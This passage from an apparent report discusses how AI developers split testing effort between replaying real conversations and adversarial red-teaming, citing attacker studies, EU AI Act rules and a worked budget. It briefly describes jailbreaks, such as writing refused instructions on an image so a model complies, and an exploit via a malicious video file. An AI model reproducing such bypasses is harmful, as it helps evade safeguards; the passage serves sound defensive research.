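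To estimate the rate of failures in real use, a developer could combine the approaches: draw prompts from recent traffic, estimate the elicitation probability of each with an unsafe version of the model, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. Angell and colleagues designed their estimates partly as inputs to such forecasts, and they propose modeling ordinary users' prompts as a next step.

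## How testers divide their effort and what rules require

Estimates of how often ordinary users will encounter a failure leave out the people who cause failures on purpose. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend imitating those people, and that decision depends partly on what they actually do.

### What real attackers do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need to make a change too small for people to see. More than fifty recent papers on defences had nonetheless allowed the attacker only a tiny change to a randomly chosen input. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car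 to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

One of the simplest attacks is the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unmodified natural inputs until the model gets one wrong. This is in effect random testing. Inception-v3 mislabels about 23% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs, so a random sample of ten has about a 93% chance of including at least one that it mislabels. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs fooled it with ordinary pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone.

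Many defences against small perturbations increased a model's errors on unaltered images, which makes the test set attack easier. These defences didn't necessarily stop crude changes either. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, drawing a line across the image at a random angle on each try, and it usually failed within about six tries.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which had failed to classify some 9,000 phishing pages confidently in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data, so a tester could have exposed much of the weakness by collecting new pages. Attackers had used decades-old tricks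 in a small group of the others. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experience from Microsoft's red team. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on an image. Another product had an outdated video-processing component that let an attacker reach internal systems with a malicious file. Testing the model alone, whether by attack or by sampling, would not have found this weakness.

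More recent evidence is limited but consistent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and can't easily query it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 12 real attacks in the incident database that were missing from a standard catalogue of attacks on AI. One was Tek Fog, an app for spreading political propaganda through hijacked accounts and social-media trends, which misused AI rather than perturbing someone's model.

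In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris re-examined eight supposedly practical or real-world attacks and concluded that ordinary security measures could have prevented most of them. One exception was the attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that contained a list of signs that a file was harmless. People who took the product apart could copy those signs into malicious files. Hardening the model was one of the few remedies, because anyone could obtain the product and study it at leisure.

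### An attacker who adapts

These records are weaker evidence about future attacks than about past ones. The phishing data included only pages the detector was unsure about, so an attack that fooled it completely would have been missing. Incident databases also depend on someone noticing an attack and working out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

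Attackers also have little reason to use difficult methods while easy ones work. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain their observations this way, since most models take little effort to jailbreak. If developers block the easy methods, some attackers may start using harder ones.

It also matters whether the attacker acts before or after the model is finished. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the model, the inputs it produces come from a fixed distribution, so a developer can collect a sample, measure the failure rate on it and train against it. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that there is no fixed distribution to sample if the attacker can study the finished model first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference, with attacks designed around how each kind of defence worked. A security test therefore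 has to include somebody who sees the defence and tries to get round it, as the repaired versions of KataGo also showed.

An attacker does not have to use small perturbations and may adapt by rewording a request, redrawing a logo or trying another part of the system. A test limited to pixel changes would miss all of these.

How much weight testers should give attackers depends on how common attackers are and how much harm they can do. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented from part of their paper on this point. Gradient attacks find errors on a tiny fraction of possible inputs, but that rarity offers little protection because an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them at will. Goodfellow thought that developers should estimate how often attackers will be present, because "never" and "always" are both usually unrealistic. In one comparison of image classifiers, a hardened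 model was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff and colleagues offer a formula for this choice. Suppose that a share p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary model has accuracy a, and a successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error. Hardening the model is worth a loss of accuracy of up to

z = pca / (1 − p + pc)

before counting the extra cost of training. With 95% accuracy, 1% attacks and equal costs, the acceptable loss is just under one percentage point. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is 48 points. The formula flatters hardening, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. Even so, the result depends far more on the cost of an attack than on small differences in accuracy.

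### How red-teamers choose their targets

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red-teaming as exploring as much as they can of an enormous space of prompts to find anything that breaks the model. The other two saw it as detecting content defined in advance, such as hate speech or answers that contradict each other.

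The testers' exploration was limited. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, which often came with someone else's definition of harm. One tester chose mostly requests for illegal advice, considering them the most important and straightforward, and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Nineteen tested only single messages, not longer conversations. Such testers may search freely for new wordings but still look for the same few harms as everyone else.

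Two projects that used real people's attempts chose their categories at different stages. One began with 22 categories of risk, and the other read what users had tried before sorting it into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that categories fixed in advance can miss unexpected harms, while categories made afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement.

Fifteen of the people interviewed were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence of how companies choose. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that industry red-teamers took their targets from developers' hints, clients, aggressive users or a manager's checklist, whereas academics relied on their own expertise and earlier research.

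Microsoft's team starts with the harm a product could do, given its abilities and users, and works back to ways of causing it. The team also imitates users who mean no harm. It asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender, and generated 50 images for each prompt to see how the model depicted each role, which is closer to sampling than to an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone works to extract it, and that most safety research overlooks the innocent user.

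The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's members, instructions and number of attempts can all change what it finds. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### What the rules ask for

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Under Recital 114, which explains the purpose of the rule, evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and either the company or independent outsiders can do the testing. Neither passage mentions perturbations, and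 human red-teamers who only write prompts would be doing adversarial testing in the ordinary sense.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Under the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories have to evaluate each model, estimate its systemic risks and monitor it after release. They also have to run lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout the model's life and a full assessment before it goes on the market.

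Article 55 doesn't require testing on a random sample of expected use, but the code comes closer to doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one appendix as requiring evaluations to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected context of use. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the code that also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company could do all of this without randomly sampling prompts from real traffic.

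The duty to estimate risk may matter more in practice. The Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, and a successful attack doesn't show how probable the harm is. A company that only red-teamed would have to estimate that probability from other sources, such as replayed conversations or monitoring after release.

These rules apply to few companies and cover only some failures. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Common but minor faults, such as inventing the result of a web search, may well not count as "systemic risk". Companies' own plans can also be vague about failures that nobody has foreseen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7% for its plans to find unknown risks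 by open-ended red-teaming, partly because the developer hardly explained the method or the expertise required.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when every part works as designed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Simulator searches and long drives in ordinary traffic can both help with this. Waymo's cars had trouble with stopped school buses, which was an unknown hazardous scenario until someone noticed it.

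### A worked budget

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chat assistant has two failures. Failure A, a misleading answer, occurs once in 2,000 conversations. Failure B, a dangerous answer, occurs once in 5 million. The developer can either replay 10,000 conversations or run 100 adversarial searches for B, each with a 5% chance of finding it.

The replay has a 99.3% chance of showing A, typically about five times, and a 0.2% chance of showing B. Five occurrences of A are consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 6,200 and 1 in 860, which is a rough but useful estimate. The searches have a 99.4% chance of finding B, but the result would be the same if B occurred once in 5 billion conversations, and testers may never search for A.

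If one search costs as much as 100 replayed conversations, the developer can mix the two. Let x be the share of the budget spent on replay, and let L_A and L_B be the harm that each failure would do in use if the tests missed it. The expected harm from missed failures is roughly

L_A · e^(−5x) + L_B · e^(−5.13(1 − x))

The first exponential is the chance that the replays all miss A, and the second is the chance that the searches all miss B. The total is smallest at

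x = 0.50 + 0.10 · ln(L_A/L_B)

If this gives a number below 0 or above 1, the whole budget should go to one method. Each tenfold change in the ratio of harms moves about 23% of the budget. A is 2,500 times as common as B, so the two do equal harm overall if one case of B is 2,500 times as bad as one case of A.

| Situation | Replays | Searches | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
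| One case of B is 100 times as bad as one of A | 8,200 | 18 | 98% | 60% |
| 2,500 times as bad | 5,000 | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| A million times as bad | 0 | 100 | 0% | 99% |
| 2,500 times as bad, with attackers | 1,800 | 82 | 59% | 99% |
| 2,500 times as bad, wide use, common failures soon fixed | 1,200 | 88 | 45% | 99% |

In the row with attackers, one conversation in 10,000 comes from somebody trying to cause B, who succeeds 5% of the time. This makes B 26 times as common as it would be by accident alone. A few attackers can change the best split considerably, even if nearly all users are harmless.

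Wider use justifies a larger testing budget, but it doesn't by itself change how the budget should be split, because it multiplies both kinds of harm equally. It does change the split if the developer will notice and fix a failure after release. In the last row, people hold 10 million conversations with the assistant, and the developer fixes any failure after 100 cases. A would reach 100 cases after 200,000 conversations, so the fix would prevent most of its harm. B would occur about twice, too seldom to be fixed. Testing before release is then worth more for B than for A. The developer can't count on an early fix for a failure that users don't notice or report, such as a plausible false statement.

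The 99% figures for B are probably too optimistic. They are correct only if the searches are independent, but searches that use the same method tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method can't find B at all, and that otherwise each search has a 10% chance of finding it. Each search still has a 5% chance on average, but the chance that 100 searches find B is only about 50%, and running another hundred would hardly help. The developer would do better to spend some of the money on a different method.

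The calculation also assumes that the developer already knows what A and B are. It allocates no budget to failures nobody has identified, because nobody can estimate their harm, so the developer has to set aside some effort to look for them. For example, people could read 500 replayed conversations without a checklist. If an unidentified failure occurs in one of every 200 conversations on average, there is a 92% chance that it appears at least once in those 500, but a reader still has to recognise that something is wrong.
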